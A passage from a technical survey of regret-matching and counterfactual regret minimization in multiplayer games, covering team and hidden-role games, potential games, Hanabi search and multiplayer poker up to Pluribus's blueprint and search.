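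Two independent papers from 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, removed the dependence on T from the regret bound. Both use predictions that draw on more past rounds as the number of players grows. Because regret stays constant, the distance from a CCE shrinks as 1/T. Soleymani and Piliouras got the same rate using only the last round, with the multiplicative rule described earlier for two-player zero-sum games.

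Optimistic Hedge with a constant step size also has regret that stops growing with T, but with three or more players it can level off at a value exponential in the size of the game. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) avoids this by adjusting the step size to the player's regret. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) proves that with only two players, a suitable constant step size keeps each player's regret to order m log m.

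These rates matter less for search before a move because the bounds have large constants. For seven players with 20 actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, Soleymani and Piliouras's bound on regret summed over all rounds is about 1,270. It guarantees an average regret of 0.1 after about 12,700 rounds, while plain regret matching guarantees this after 2,000. The newer rule's guarantee is better only after about 80,000 rounds. Ha and Luo's constant is larger, and their bound is better than regret matching's only after about 82 million rounds. The new bounds also assume that players see exact average payoffs, rather than payoffs against sampled actions.

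A faster rate doesn't change which outcomes are possible in the limit either. Both players have negative regret in the run that alternates between (A, a) and (B, b), so no bound on external regret can exclude it, however tight.

### Merging a team into one player

Some multiplayer games have only two sides. In bridge, two partners play against two others. Partners share every gain and loss, and one side's gain is the other's loss. If each pair acted as a single player, the game would be two-player zero-sum and the Nash guarantee would apply.

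A small game shows how much merging can matter. Two teammates and one opponent each show Heads or Tails. The team wins a point from the opponent if the teammates match and the opponent shows the other side. If the three players run regret matching separately from a uniform start, each finds its two actions tied, so all three keep playing uniformly. The teammates match half the time, and the opponent differs from them in half of those cases, so the team averages 1/4 of a point per round.

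If one learner chooses for both teammates, it has four joint actions. Against a uniform opponent, Heads–Heads and Tails–Tails each earn 1/2, and the two mismatches earn 0. After one round, the regrets are 1/4 for each matching pair and −1/4 for each mismatch. The learner therefore mixes evenly between the two matching pairs, and the team averages 1/2, which is the value of the merged game.

To play this strategy, the teammates toss a coin together before the game, out of the opponent's sight, and both act on the result. Game theorists call this solution a team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation. The team chooses a distribution over joint plans that maximises its worst-case payoff, and the teammates draw one plan from it in advance, so they don't need to communicate during play. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997) studied the version without a shared coin,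 in which teammates randomise independently. In that version, the team can guarantee only 1/4 in the coin game.

Regret matching works on the merged game because it treats each of the team's joint actions as a single action. The average strategy is a distribution over whole plans, so it keeps the information that a search with separate players discards.

#### The cost of private information

Merging takes a lot of computation when teammates hold private information. Suppose two partners in a card game each hold a card of one of 13 ranks. The partners can't see each other's cards, so the merged player must not use one partner's card to choose the other's action. It has to decide in advance what each partner will do with every possible card. With three actions, there are 3^13, or about 1.6 million, possible plans for a single decision by one partner. A lone player making the same decision would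 need only 39 regret totals, one for each combination of card and action.

The merged player knows the first partner's card when choosing for that partner but must ignore it when choosing for the second. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) assumes perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what it knew, so its usual guarantee doesn't cover this merged player. Even finding the team's best response to a fixed opponent is NP-hard in general.

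One way to reduce the computation is to avoid writing out every joint plan. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, start with a short list of joint plans and solve the zero-sum game restricted to that list. They then search for the joint plan that does best against the opponent's resulting strategy, add it to the list and solve again. When no new plan does better, the solution is exact. However, each search for a new plan is itself a hard problem.

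*A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces an imaginary coordinator for each team. The coordinator sees only the information that all its team members share, and tells each member what to do with each card they might hold. The result is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, so CFR and subgame solving work on it, but it can be exponentially larger than the original game.

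*Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2023) shrinks this representation by merging situations that a coordinator can treat alike. Its size then grows exponentially only with how much the teammates don't know about one another. This makes small team games tractable, but not bridge, in which each player can hold any of 635 billion hands.

### When players don't know their teammates

Merging also assumes that the teams are known from the start. In hidden-role games such as Mafia, Werewolf and The Resistance: Avalon, players learn their roles privately, and most of the game is working out who is on which side.

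Five-player Avalon has three members of the Resistance and two Spies, who know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the Spies are. In each round, a leader proposes a group for a mission and everyone votes on it openly. Each member of an approved group secretly chooses whether to make the mission succeed or fail, and the players learn only how many chose to fail it. Three failed missions win the game for the Spies. After three successes, one of the Spies, the Assassin, guesses who Merlin is, and the Spies win if the guess is right. Merlin must therefore guide the others without being identified.

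#### DeepRole

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, which plays this version of Avalon. DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to deal Merlin, the Assassin and the other Spy among five players, based on what everyone has seen. At each decision, it looks a short way ahead and runs CFR for all five players. At the edge of the search, a neural network estimates each side's chance of winning under each of the 60 deals. The network learned from the program's own solutions, starting with positions near the end of the game and working back.

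After each public event, DeepRole updates the probability of each deal using the strategies it has just computed, and it removes deals that contradict the facts. If two players go on a mission and two votes to fail come back, both are Spies, so every deal in which either is not a Spy gets probability zero. Removing these deals matters because the deduction holds however people play, even if the computed strategies are wrong about how they play.

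DeepRole is not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, because its five simulated players minimise their regrets separately, and each has teammates whose actions should fit with its own. The evidence for it comes from its results against earlier hand-written and learned programs, which it beat, and from later games with people on a website. The table shows how often the player in the fifth seat won, depending on who filled the other four.

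| Other four players | Person in the fifth seat | DeepRole in the fifth seat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| People | 48.1% | 60.0% |

DeepRole did better than a person both when playing with four copies of DeepRole and when playing with four people, although it couldn't talk to the other players. The first result is solid, because the standard errors are about one percentage point. The second is less certain, because its standard error is 5.5 points, which corresponds to only about 80 games, so the 12-point advantage is only about two standard errors. But the second comparison is more informative, because four copies of DeepRole share a way of playing that a human newcomer doesn't know, whereas a group of people had no reason to play in a way that suited DeepRole.

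#### What an equilibrium would mean here

The team-maxmin solution doesn't carry over directly to hidden-role games. If the members of the Resistance could share a secret random password before the game, they could identify one another at once. But nobody knows who is in the Resistance until the roles are dealt, so any earlier agreement would include the future Spies.

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first rigorous definition of equilibrium for these games. How hard the best equilibrium is to find depends on whether players can send messages, and whether they can do so privately. If they can send private messages and the Resistance is a majority, its members can use cryptographic methods to imitate a trusted coordinator without knowing who the Spies are. The game then becomes a two-player zero-sum game again, between the coordinator and the Spies, and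 its size stays manageable for a fixed number of players. In most other cases, finding the best equilibrium is computationally hard.

They used this to solve five- and six-player Avalon exactly. In the five-player version with Merlin, the Resistance wins two-thirds of the time. It can't do better, because an Assassin who picks one of the three Resistance members at random finds Merlin a third of the time. When DeepRole filled all five seats, the Resistance won only 34.4% of games. Much of this gap may come from the private messages, which DeepRole did not have, so the gap doesn't measure how far DeepRole was from the best possible play under its own rules.

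#### Agents that talk

People play these games largely by talking, and later programs use language models to do the same, at first with poor results. In *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT won 22.2% of games on the Resistance side against simple rule-based Spies, while a rule-based player in the same position won 38.2%.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) returned to CFR in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent Space Policy Optimization*. Their program sorts possible statements into types, such as claiming a role or accusing someone, which turns free conversation into a game with a manageable list of actions. CFR computes a strategy for that game, and the researchers train the language model to speak accordingly. They then repeat the cycle with the new model, whose statements may fall into new types. The resulting agents beat earlier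 Werewolf programs. CFR has no more of a guarantee here than in DeepRole, and its strategy also depends on how well the types capture what players mean.

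## Regret matching when all players want the same outcome

A team with no opponent, like the two colleagues looking for each other, is simpler than the team games above because nobody is trying to exploit it. In such games, RM+ provably reaches a Nash equilibrium with its current strategies, not only its average ones. Plain regret matching can take exponentially long to do the same, and neither rule is guaranteed to find a good equilibrium.

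### One function for all the players

The proofs cover potential games, a class slightly wider than identical-interest games. In a potential game, a single function Φ, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. In an identical-interest game, Φ is the shared payoff.

In a traffic example, the payoffs differ. Two drivers each choose between North, where the delay equals the number of drivers who choose it, and South, where the delay is always 2.1. The table shows delays as negative payoffs.

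| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | −2, −2 (Φ = −3) | −1, −2.1 (Φ = −3.1) |
| **South** | −2.1, −1 (Φ = −3.1) | −2.1, −2.1 (Φ = −4.2) |

Φ is minus the sum of the delays the drivers would meet on arrival if they joined the roads one at a time. Two drivers on North would meet delays of 1 and 2, so Φ is −3. If one of them moves to South, that driver loses 0.1 and Φ also falls by 0.1.

When players randomize, Φ is its expected value over their actions, and the rule about switching alone still holds. A set of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player can raise Φ alone. The cell with the highest Φ is always an equilibrium, so every finite potential game has one in pure strategies. Cells with lower Φ can be equilibria too. For the two colleagues, meeting at the station (worth 1) is an equilibrium even though both would prefer the café (worth 2).

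### A question that stayed open for two decades

If players in a potential game take turns improving their payoffs, they can never cycle, because each improvement raises the potential function Φ. Regret matching instead responds to regret accumulated over the whole run, and players can have low regret without ever being near a Nash equilibrium.

Anagnostides and colleagues illustrate this with a learner trying to maximise a function of one variable. Suppose the learner's choices repeat the cycle 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, and the function's slopes at those points are 2, −1, −2 and 1. The slopes add up to 0, and so do the products of slope and position, so the learner has zero regret against the slopes it has seen. Yet the function is steep at all four points, so a small step in the right direction from any of them would increase it.

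Whether regret matching reaches Nash equilibria in potential games was a recognised open problem by 2007. Earlier results covered modified versions of the rule. In *Regret-Based Continuous-Time Dynamics* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in two-player potential games the joint distribution of play converges to the set of Nash equilibria. Their main analysis is in continuous time, and their proof for discrete rounds uses a variant that Anagnostides and colleagues call somewhat artificial.

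Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, made two changes to regret-based rules. Players gradually forget old regrets, and they sometimes repeat their last action even when another looks better. With both changes, play converges with probability one to a pure Nash equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game, meaning a game where some sequence of improvements by single players leads from any joint action to a pure equilibrium. This class includes all potential games. As in Hart and Mas-Colell's original procedure, repeating actions matters because it leaves a chance that exactly one player switches, which raises the potential in a potential game.

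For a closely related rule with the same two changes, Marden's proof suggests that convergence time grows exponentially with the number of players and actions. In simulations, the rule converged much faster. When 100 drivers chose among 10 roads each day, traffic fluctuated at first and then settled.

### Why RM+ climbs

Anagnostides and colleagues resolved the question for unmodified RM+ in work presented at ICLR 2026. Their argument is simplest when the players update in turn.

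Consider one player's update. Let R(a) be its totals beforehand, r(a) the regrets it has just calculated, and R′(a) the new totals, which add up to s. Let q(a) = R′(a) − R(a) be the change in each total. The new strategy plays each action with probability R′(a)/s. If the others stay put, its gain D over the old strategy is the average of r(a) under these probabilities, so

s × D = sum of R′(a) × r(a).

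Wherever R′(a) is above 0, RM+ did not reset it, so that total changed by exactly r(a). We can therefore replace r(a) with q(a):

s × D = sum of R′(a) × q(a) = sum of R(a) × q(a) + sum of q(a)².

Without resets, the sum of R(a) × q(a) would be 0, by the orthogonality step in the proof of the regret bound. Resets can only raise q(a), so the sum is never negative. The total for the best response rises by the player's whole best-response gap, which is how much it could gain by switching to that action. Hence

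D ≥ gap² / s.

In a potential game, Φ rises by D as well.

Suppose one colleague is at the café and the other has regret totals of 0 for the café and 4 for the station. The second colleague's gap is 2, so the café's total rises to 2. The colleague now goes there with probability 2/6 and gains 2/3 on average, which equals 2²/6. If the station's total had been 40, the average gain would have been only 4/42, or about 0.1, so larger totals slow the improvement in payoff.

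The √(mT) bound on the totals implies that s is at most m√t after t rounds. Φ therefore rises by at least ε²/(m√t) in any round where some player has a gap above ε, and by at least ε²√T/m over T such rounds. But Φ cannot rise by more than F, the difference between its highest and lowest values. So T is at most (mF)²/ε⁴, and after that many rounds play must have reached an ε-Nash equilibrium.

This proof covers a version in which a player skips its turn when its gap is ε or less, and the run ends when everyone skips. The ordinary version, in which everyone always updates, also needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, with a larger constant.

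Anagnostides and colleagues improved the dependence on ε by discounting. If the program multiplies every total by 1 − γ after each update, s stays below m/√γ however long the run lasts, and on the order of 1/ε² rounds are enough.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, showed that discounting is unnecessary for this. Let L and L′ be the lengths of the player's vector of totals before and after an update. Since the sum of R′(a) × R(a) is at most L′ × L, the equation for s × D gives

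s × D ≥ L′ × (L′ − L).

And s is at most √m × L′, so L′ − L is at most √m × D. The totals can grow only when Φ rises, and Φ can rise by at most F overall. With a sharper constant, they proved that the total regret of a player who starts from zero never exceeds √(m − 1) × F, however many rounds are played.

The table compares the bounds for players who skip their turn when their gap is small. The last column assumes 10 actions each, a potential with a range of 1 and a target of ε = 0.1.

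| Rule and analysis | Rounds to an ε-Nash equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RM+, Anagnostides and colleagues | 1 + (mF)²/ε⁴ | about 1,000,000 |
| RM+ forgetting 1% a round, Anagnostides and colleagues | 1 + mF/(ε²√γ) | about 10,000 |
| RM+, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | 1 + √(m(m − 1)) × F²/ε² | about 950 |

The discounted bound improves as the program discounts past regrets more heavily. This makes sense when players share a potential and take turns, because any improvement against the others' current strategies raises that potential. In the coin game, players who discounted this heavily would keep cycling through the same strategies.

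Simultaneous updates are harder to analyse, because two changes that would each raise Φ alone can lower it together. Anagnostides and colleagues start every player with large totals so that strategies change slowly, and RM+ then still converges in order 1/ε⁴ rounds. If the totals start at zero, as they normally do in programs, their guarantee weakens to order 1/ε⁸. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's faster rate does not cover simultaneous updates in general, but it does apply when the game is symmetric and all players start with the same strategy.

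Experiments had shown that the rule worked well on similar problems before these guarantees were proved. Anagnostides and colleagues describe tests on decision problems in which a single player forgets earlier moves. RM+ clearly outperformed methods based on gradient descent in these tests. The predictive variants, which are very fast in two-player zero-sum games, generally did worse than the plain ones.

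### Why plain regret matching can stall

The proof for RM+ relies on the best response's total rising by the player's whole gap. Under plain regret matching, that total may be far below 0. The player then keeps choosing the worse action until the better one's total rises above 0, as in the earlier example with totals of −100 and 100, and Φ does not change until then.

Anagnostides and colleagues built a family of identical-interest games in which these delays compound. Here is a small example, in which both players receive the payoff shown.

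| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **2** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **5** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start at row 5 and column 5 and move to row 1 and column 1 in the next round. From there, the payoffs 1 to 7 form a spiral. Player 1 can raise the payoff from 1 to 2 by changing row, player 2 can then raise it from 2 to 3 by changing column, and so on, until they reach 7 and neither can improve.

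We can find the first round in which the players have a positive probability of reaching each payoff by computing the updates with exact average payoffs and simultaneous moves.

| Payoff | Plain regret matching | RM+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 44 | 9 |
| 6 | 202 | 12 |
| 7 | 1,155 | 17 |

While the players earn 3 a round at row 4 and column 4, row 2 would earn 4, so its total rises by 1 a round. Row 3 and column 3 would earn nothing, so their totals fall by 3 a round. The longer one action takes to recover, the further the totals of later ones fall. Row 3's total is about −155 when it starts to recover steadily, and it then gains only 1 a round. Column 3's total is about −948 by the time the players settle on a payoff of 6, so player 2 doesn't switch to column 3 for more than 900 rounds, even though switching would immediately raise the payoff by 1.

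The general game has m rows and columns in the spiral and payoffs up to 2m − 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the players spend at least (k − 2)!/2^(k−3) rounds at payoff k when k is at least 4. For m = 10, that means at least 16!/2^15, or about 640 million, rounds at payoff 18. The bound is very loose. In the small game above, it guarantees only three rounds at payoff 6, but the players actually spend 953 there. The result also holds for alternating updates, and a modified game gives the same kind of delay when both players start by choosing uniformly at random.

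Plain regret matching still has low regret throughout. Always playing column 3 would have earned player 2 nothing in most of the early rounds, so over the whole run the player has no reason to regret avoiding it. The joint distribution of play therefore comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in order 1/ε² rounds. In the same games, the current strategies need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium. Monitoring regret alone would not reveal this slow convergence.

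Anagnostides and colleagues left three questions open:

- Can RM+ have regret that grows like √T in a potential game? Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's constant bound rules this out when players update in turn, but not for simultaneous updates in general.
- Does plain regret matching always converge eventually if players update in turn?
- Do the results for RM+ survive noisy payoffs, such as those from sampled actions?

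The last question matters most for search, because a program playing a game with many players usually has to sample the others' actions, and a player's update can then lower Φ by accident. Zhang, Lerer and Brown (2022), in *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization*, note that RM+ does well when players use their full mixed strategies in each round but poorly when they sample. RM+ may therefore be the wrong choice for a seven-player search, even though it has the better theory.

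### Settling for a poor equilibrium

Suppose two players receive the same payoff from this table.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| **b** | −30 | 10 | 2 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, a and b each earn (10 − 30 + 2)/3 = −6, and c earns 2. The uniform strategy earns −10/3. After one round, each player's regrets are −8/3 for a, −8/3 for b and 16/3 for c, so both players choose c in round 2. Against c, every action earns 2, so the cumulative regrets stay fixed and both players choose c forever. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, and average regret goes to zero, but each player earns only a fifth of what they could have had.

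RM+ does the same. Φ has more than one point where no player can increase it alone, and the rule stops at whichever one it reaches. Choosing c is also reasonable, because it is the best action for a player who has no idea what the partner will do.

The outcome depends on the strategies the players start with. Action a beats c whenever the partner is more than four times as likely to choose a as b, because meeting at a gains 8 over the safe payoff and a mismatch loses 32. If both players start from a blueprint that plays a, b and c with probabilities 50%, 10% and 40%, regret matching puts all its weight on a by round 3, and they earn 10 from then on. The search cannot choose a convention by itself, so the blueprint's slight preference for one determines which they reach.

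Merging the players into a single learner that chooses both actions, as in team games, also avoids the trap. By the fourth round, this learner has dropped every pair of actions except the two worth 10. But if two programs ran this calculation separately and each drew a pair independently, they would mismatch half the time and average −10. To avoid this, they would need a shared random seed or a rule for breaking ties.

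When players' payoffs differ, an equilibrium can also be poor because Φ need not measure their total payoff. In the traffic example, both drivers take North, for a total delay of 4, although splitting up would cost only 3.1. Marden proposes a toll that makes the potential equal to the total payoff. With k drivers on a road, each pays k − 1 times the delay added by the last driver. Two drivers on North would each pay 1, raising each driver's cost to 3, so one of them would switch to South. Tolls cannot help in the game with a, b and c, where Φ is already the shared payoff and the difficulty is getting two players to move together.

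#### Cooperation and the speed of learning

Zhang, Lerer and Brown tested how shared interests affect regret matching, using a variant called greedy weights. After each round, the program sets how heavily that round counts to minimise the sum of the squares of the players' positive average regrets. This step takes little compute because it reuses regrets the program has already calculated.

The first experiment used randomly generated games between pure cooperation and pure zero-sum. Any payoff table splits into a cooperative part, in which every player receives the average of all the players' payoffs, and a remainder that sums to zero. Each game was scored by the relative size of its remainder, from 0 for pure cooperation to 1 for pure zero-sum. After 1,000 rounds of greedy weights, more cooperative games had lower remaining regret, and the correlation was strong. It was much weaker for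 plain regret matching.

The explanation in the greedy weights paper is that a cooperative game always has a pure equilibrium. Once the players happen to play one, greedy weights can give that round an arbitrarily large weight, so the earlier rounds stop mattering. Plain regret matching has to keep running until later rounds dilute the earlier ones.

This experiment measured regret but not joint payoff. In the game with a, b and c, the players stop accumulating regret after the first round, which is about as fast as learning can be, yet they earn 2 instead of 10. Falling regret shows that play is approaching some CCE, and a purely cooperative game can have many CCEs with very different payoffs.

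Zhang, Lerer and Brown measured joint payoff in a separate test on 100 random games with seven players, ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. After 1,000 rounds, the players' total payoff averaged 4.16 under greedy weights and 3.50 under plain regret matching. A randomly chosen outcome gives an expected total of 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, so plain regret matching did no better than chance. Greedy weights did better, but still reached only about 0.59 per player. These games were random mixtures of cooperation and conflict, not purely cooperative games.

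Greedy weights also converged to a CCE orders of magnitude faster on the opening turn of Diplomacy, with each power restricted to its ten most likely orders. In games with chance events, if the program samples the dice or cards, the method tends to give more weight to rounds in which the players were lucky, which biases the result.

### Search that keeps the blueprint's conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and share a score of at most 25. Good play depends on conventions about what a hint implies. A solver that started from uniform strategies could easily lose these conventions, just as regret matching lost a and b.

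SPARTA, which Lerer and others introduced in 2020, searches in Hanabi without regret matching. In its basic form, one player searches while the others follow the blueprint. The searching player works out which hands it might hold, given how the blueprint would have acted. For each legal action, it samples hands and simulates the rest of the game with everyone, including itself, following the blueprint after that action. It then takes the action with the highest average score.

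This search should not do worse than the blueprint if its estimates are accurate. The player considers the blueprint's own action along with the alternatives and can predict its partners' behaviour exactly, so, apart from sampling error, it departs from the blueprint only when another action has a higher expected score. Regret matching lacks this guarantee because it recomputes the partners' strategies along with the player's own.

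In the game with a, b and c, if the blueprint tells both players to choose a, the searching player's three actions earn 10, −30 and 2, so it keeps a. If the blueprint tells both to choose c, all three actions earn 2 and the searching player has no reason to change. A lone searcher therefore does no worse than the blueprint, but it cannot move the team to a convention that needs two players to change at once.

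Letting several players search together could raise that limit, but it takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that SPARTA takes 4 seconds a move when one player searches over about 20 possible actions, using five processor cores and a graphics card. Planning one move for each of two players would mean comparing about 20^20 joint policies, because the second player needs a reply to each of the first player's possible actions. The paper proposes RL search, which adjusts the blueprint's neural network by reinforcement learning during play instead of testing every option. RL search did slightly better than SPARTA in ordinary two-player Hanabi, where the blueprint was already very strong, and much better in a harder variant with only two hints.

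By 2022, programs that used search scored close to the maximum when playing with copies of themselves. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the best results at that time.

| Players | Blueprint | Search | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learned by reinforcement learning | RL search | 24.62 |
| 3 | Hand-written rules | SPARTA | 24.83 |
| 4 | Hand-written rules | SPARTA | 24.96 |
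| 5 | Hand-written rules | SPARTA | 24.94 |

For three or more players, the best blueprints were conventions written by people, and search only refined them. These scores also depend on every player knowing the same conventions, and a human partner would not know them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) therefore trained a blueprint to imitate people's moves and penalised SPARTA for deviating from it. The resulting program predicted human moves as well as the blueprint or slightly better, and scored much higher than the blueprint in self-play.

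## Poker with three to six players

Poker players have almost no shared interests, because whatever one wins, the others lose. The average strategy from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player poker, but not with three or more players, even though the payoffs still sum to zero. Multiplayer poker was the first large test of CFR without that guarantee.

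### Three players and a few cards

*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) tested CFR on two small games before trying full poker. Three-player Kuhn poker works like the two-player game but adds a Ten to the deck. Three-player Leduc hold'em has eight cards, raises, and a second betting round after a shared card is turned face up.

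After 100 million iterations, they measured how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other two kept their strategies. The table gives these gains in antes per hand, where an ante is the chip each player puts in at the start.

| Game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.111 |

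The Kuhn strategies form a 0.0045-Nash equilibrium, while the Leduc strategies are much further from equilibrium, and theory predicted neither result. In Leduc, player 1 lost an average of 0.24 antes a hand and could have halved that loss by changing strategy.

Later work suggests that the success in Kuhn poker was partly luck. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) remarks that CFR "happened to converge" there. Its own method writes the conditions for an equilibrium as equations and solves them directly. The method took under 2.5 seconds once dominated actions were removed, but it could not solve the full game within 24 hours. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tightened the limits on the equations' variables and solved the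 full game in 1.1 seconds. With one more card in the deck, the improved method found no solution in eight hours, although each player has only 20 decision points in that game.

Ganzfried also compared approximate methods on the five- and six-card games, running each for 20,000 iterations. In the five-card game, CFR's average strategies improved quickly for several hundred iterations and then became much worse. Fictitious play did better than CFR in both games. Projected exploitability descent, which adjusts all the strategies in small steps to reduce the sum of the players' best-response gains, improved more steadily but did worse than CFR and fictitious play in the six-card game. Running 1,000 iterations of fictitious play and then switching to descent gave the best results, bringing the largest best-response gain below 0.0001 antes.

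In a two-player zero-sum game, more iterations of CFR always improve the guarantee. With three players, a longer run can produce worse strategies, so a programmer has to measure how much each player could gain by switching to a best response to know when to stop. This is easy in these games but infeasible in full poker.

CFR can also need too much memory and computing time. For this reason, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used a different learning method to train programs for three-player Liar's Poker, a related bluffing game. That method's convergence guarantee also covers only two-player games.

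### Winning competitions with crude strategies

Three-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes, has about 5 × 10^17 information sets. CFR would need hundreds of petabytes of memory to store a regret total for every action. Programmers therefore use an abstraction, which sorts similar hands into buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way.

Abou Risk and Szafron's crudest program sorted hands into two buckets in each betting round, so it distinguished only between above-average and below-average hands. Another used 16 buckets but did not keep track of the buckets from earlier rounds. In the researchers' own tournaments, both ranked above Poki, which had won the multiplayer event of the 2008 Computer Poker Competition.

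The 2009 competition had two three-player events. One ranked programs by total winnings. The other repeatedly eliminated the worst program and recalculated the scores, which rewards programs that are hard to beat. The 16-bucket program and a variant of it finished first and second in both. They won 319 and 299 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose 500.

To test how well a player can do just by avoiding errors, Gibson entered the two-player Kuhn poker strategies described earlier in a mock tournament, scored in the same two ways. He added a player that avoided all iteratively dominated actions (calling a bet with the Jack, folding the King and betting with the Queen) and otherwise chose at random. It tied with all three equilibrium strategies head-to-head, and the four shared first place in the elimination event. It also had the highest total winnings,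 at 43 thousandths of a chip per game compared with 33 to 36 for the equilibrium strategies, because it won more from a player who chose at random.

Despite the tie, it is not an equilibrium strategy. When it acts first, it bets the Jack as often as the King, so an opponent with the Queen should always call. None of the entrants exploited this. A strategy with a large weakness can therefore do well in a tournament if no opponent looks for it.

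Gibson's entry won both three-player events in 2012. It used very fine buckets for the 0.023% of betting sequences that came up often or involved many chips, and coarse ones for the rest. In the final round of the elimination event, it won 23 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95% confidence interval of ±8, while its two remaining opponents lost 9 and 14. It also beat the 2009, 2010 and 2011 winners.

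### Dropping the average strategy

In two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee covers only the average strategies, so a program that discards them has no guarantee. The current strategies can cycle forever. When Gibson ran CFR on 2-1 Hold'em with its normal payoffs, the average strategy approached equilibrium and the current strategy clearly did not.

With three players, low regret constrains only the joint distribution of play, so using the current strategy instead of the average gives up no equilibrium guarantee. Gibson's theorems on dominated actions are, if anything, a reason to prefer the current strategy, because dominated actions tend to drop out of it entirely, while their share of the average only shrinks towards zero.

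CFR's updates never use the average strategy, so a program that keeps only the current strategy stores one number per action instead of two. Gibson reran the computation behind the 2012 winner and kept only the current strategy. The average strategy had won 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the previous three champions after 20 days of computation. The current strategy did better after 5 days, with half the memory. In an earlier test on a smaller abstraction, the average strategy needed about ten times as many iterations to play as well as the current one.

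These tests used fixed opponents from past competitions, so they show that the current strategy plays well against those opponents but don't measure how hard it is to exploit. Gibson could not tell whether the faster removal of dominated actions explained the difference.

### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, the computer scientist Michael Wellman, who was not involved, said it had been unclear before Pluribus whether methods that worked with three players would reach the highest professional level.

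#### The blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play and using no human games. It used a sampled form of CFR, with linear weighting early in the run. Later, it skipped most actions with extremely negative regret in 95% of iterations. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 to rent.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, agree with Gibson that the average strategy has "no theoretical benefit" in six-player poker. They kept a true average only for the first betting round. For later rounds, they averaged snapshots of the current strategy saved every 200 minutes.

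#### The search

Pluribus normally follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches in the other three. Each search has several parts:

- For every player, Pluribus keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It updates them after each betting round by assuming that everyone has followed the strategies it computed itself.
- It sets up a subgame that begins at the start of the current betting round, so the opponents' strategies earlier in the round can still change. It keeps its own past choices fixed for the hand it actually holds.
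- If more than two players begin the second betting round, the search stops at the third round or after a second raise, whichever comes first. In later rounds, or with two players, it runs to the end of the hand.
- Where the search stops early, each remaining player chooses one of four ways to play the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. The others multiply the blueprint's probability of folding, calling or raising by five and rescale.
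- CFR solves the subgame for every hand Pluribus might hold, and Pluribus then acts on the hand it has. If it bet only with strong hands, the others would learn to fold.

Suppose the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%. The version biased towards folding has weights of 100, 50 and 30, so it folds about 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%.

Pluribus's search extends the two-player method that Brown and colleagues illustrated with Rock-Paper-Scissors. That method made the searching player too defensive because only the opponent could choose among strategies for play beyond the search's depth limit, whereas Pluribus gives every player that choice. Both versions are theoretically sound for two-player zero-sum games, but this guarantee does not extend to six players.

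The first part of the search is risky even with two players, because opponents may not have followed the strategies Pluribus assigns to them. Brown and Sandholm chose it because it tends to win more in practice than methods with guarantees. Pluribus also plays the strategy from the search's final iteration instead of the average, which can still include poor actions. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this might make Pluribus more exploitable, but they think the final strategy is too unpredictable for anyone to take advantage of.

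#### The matches

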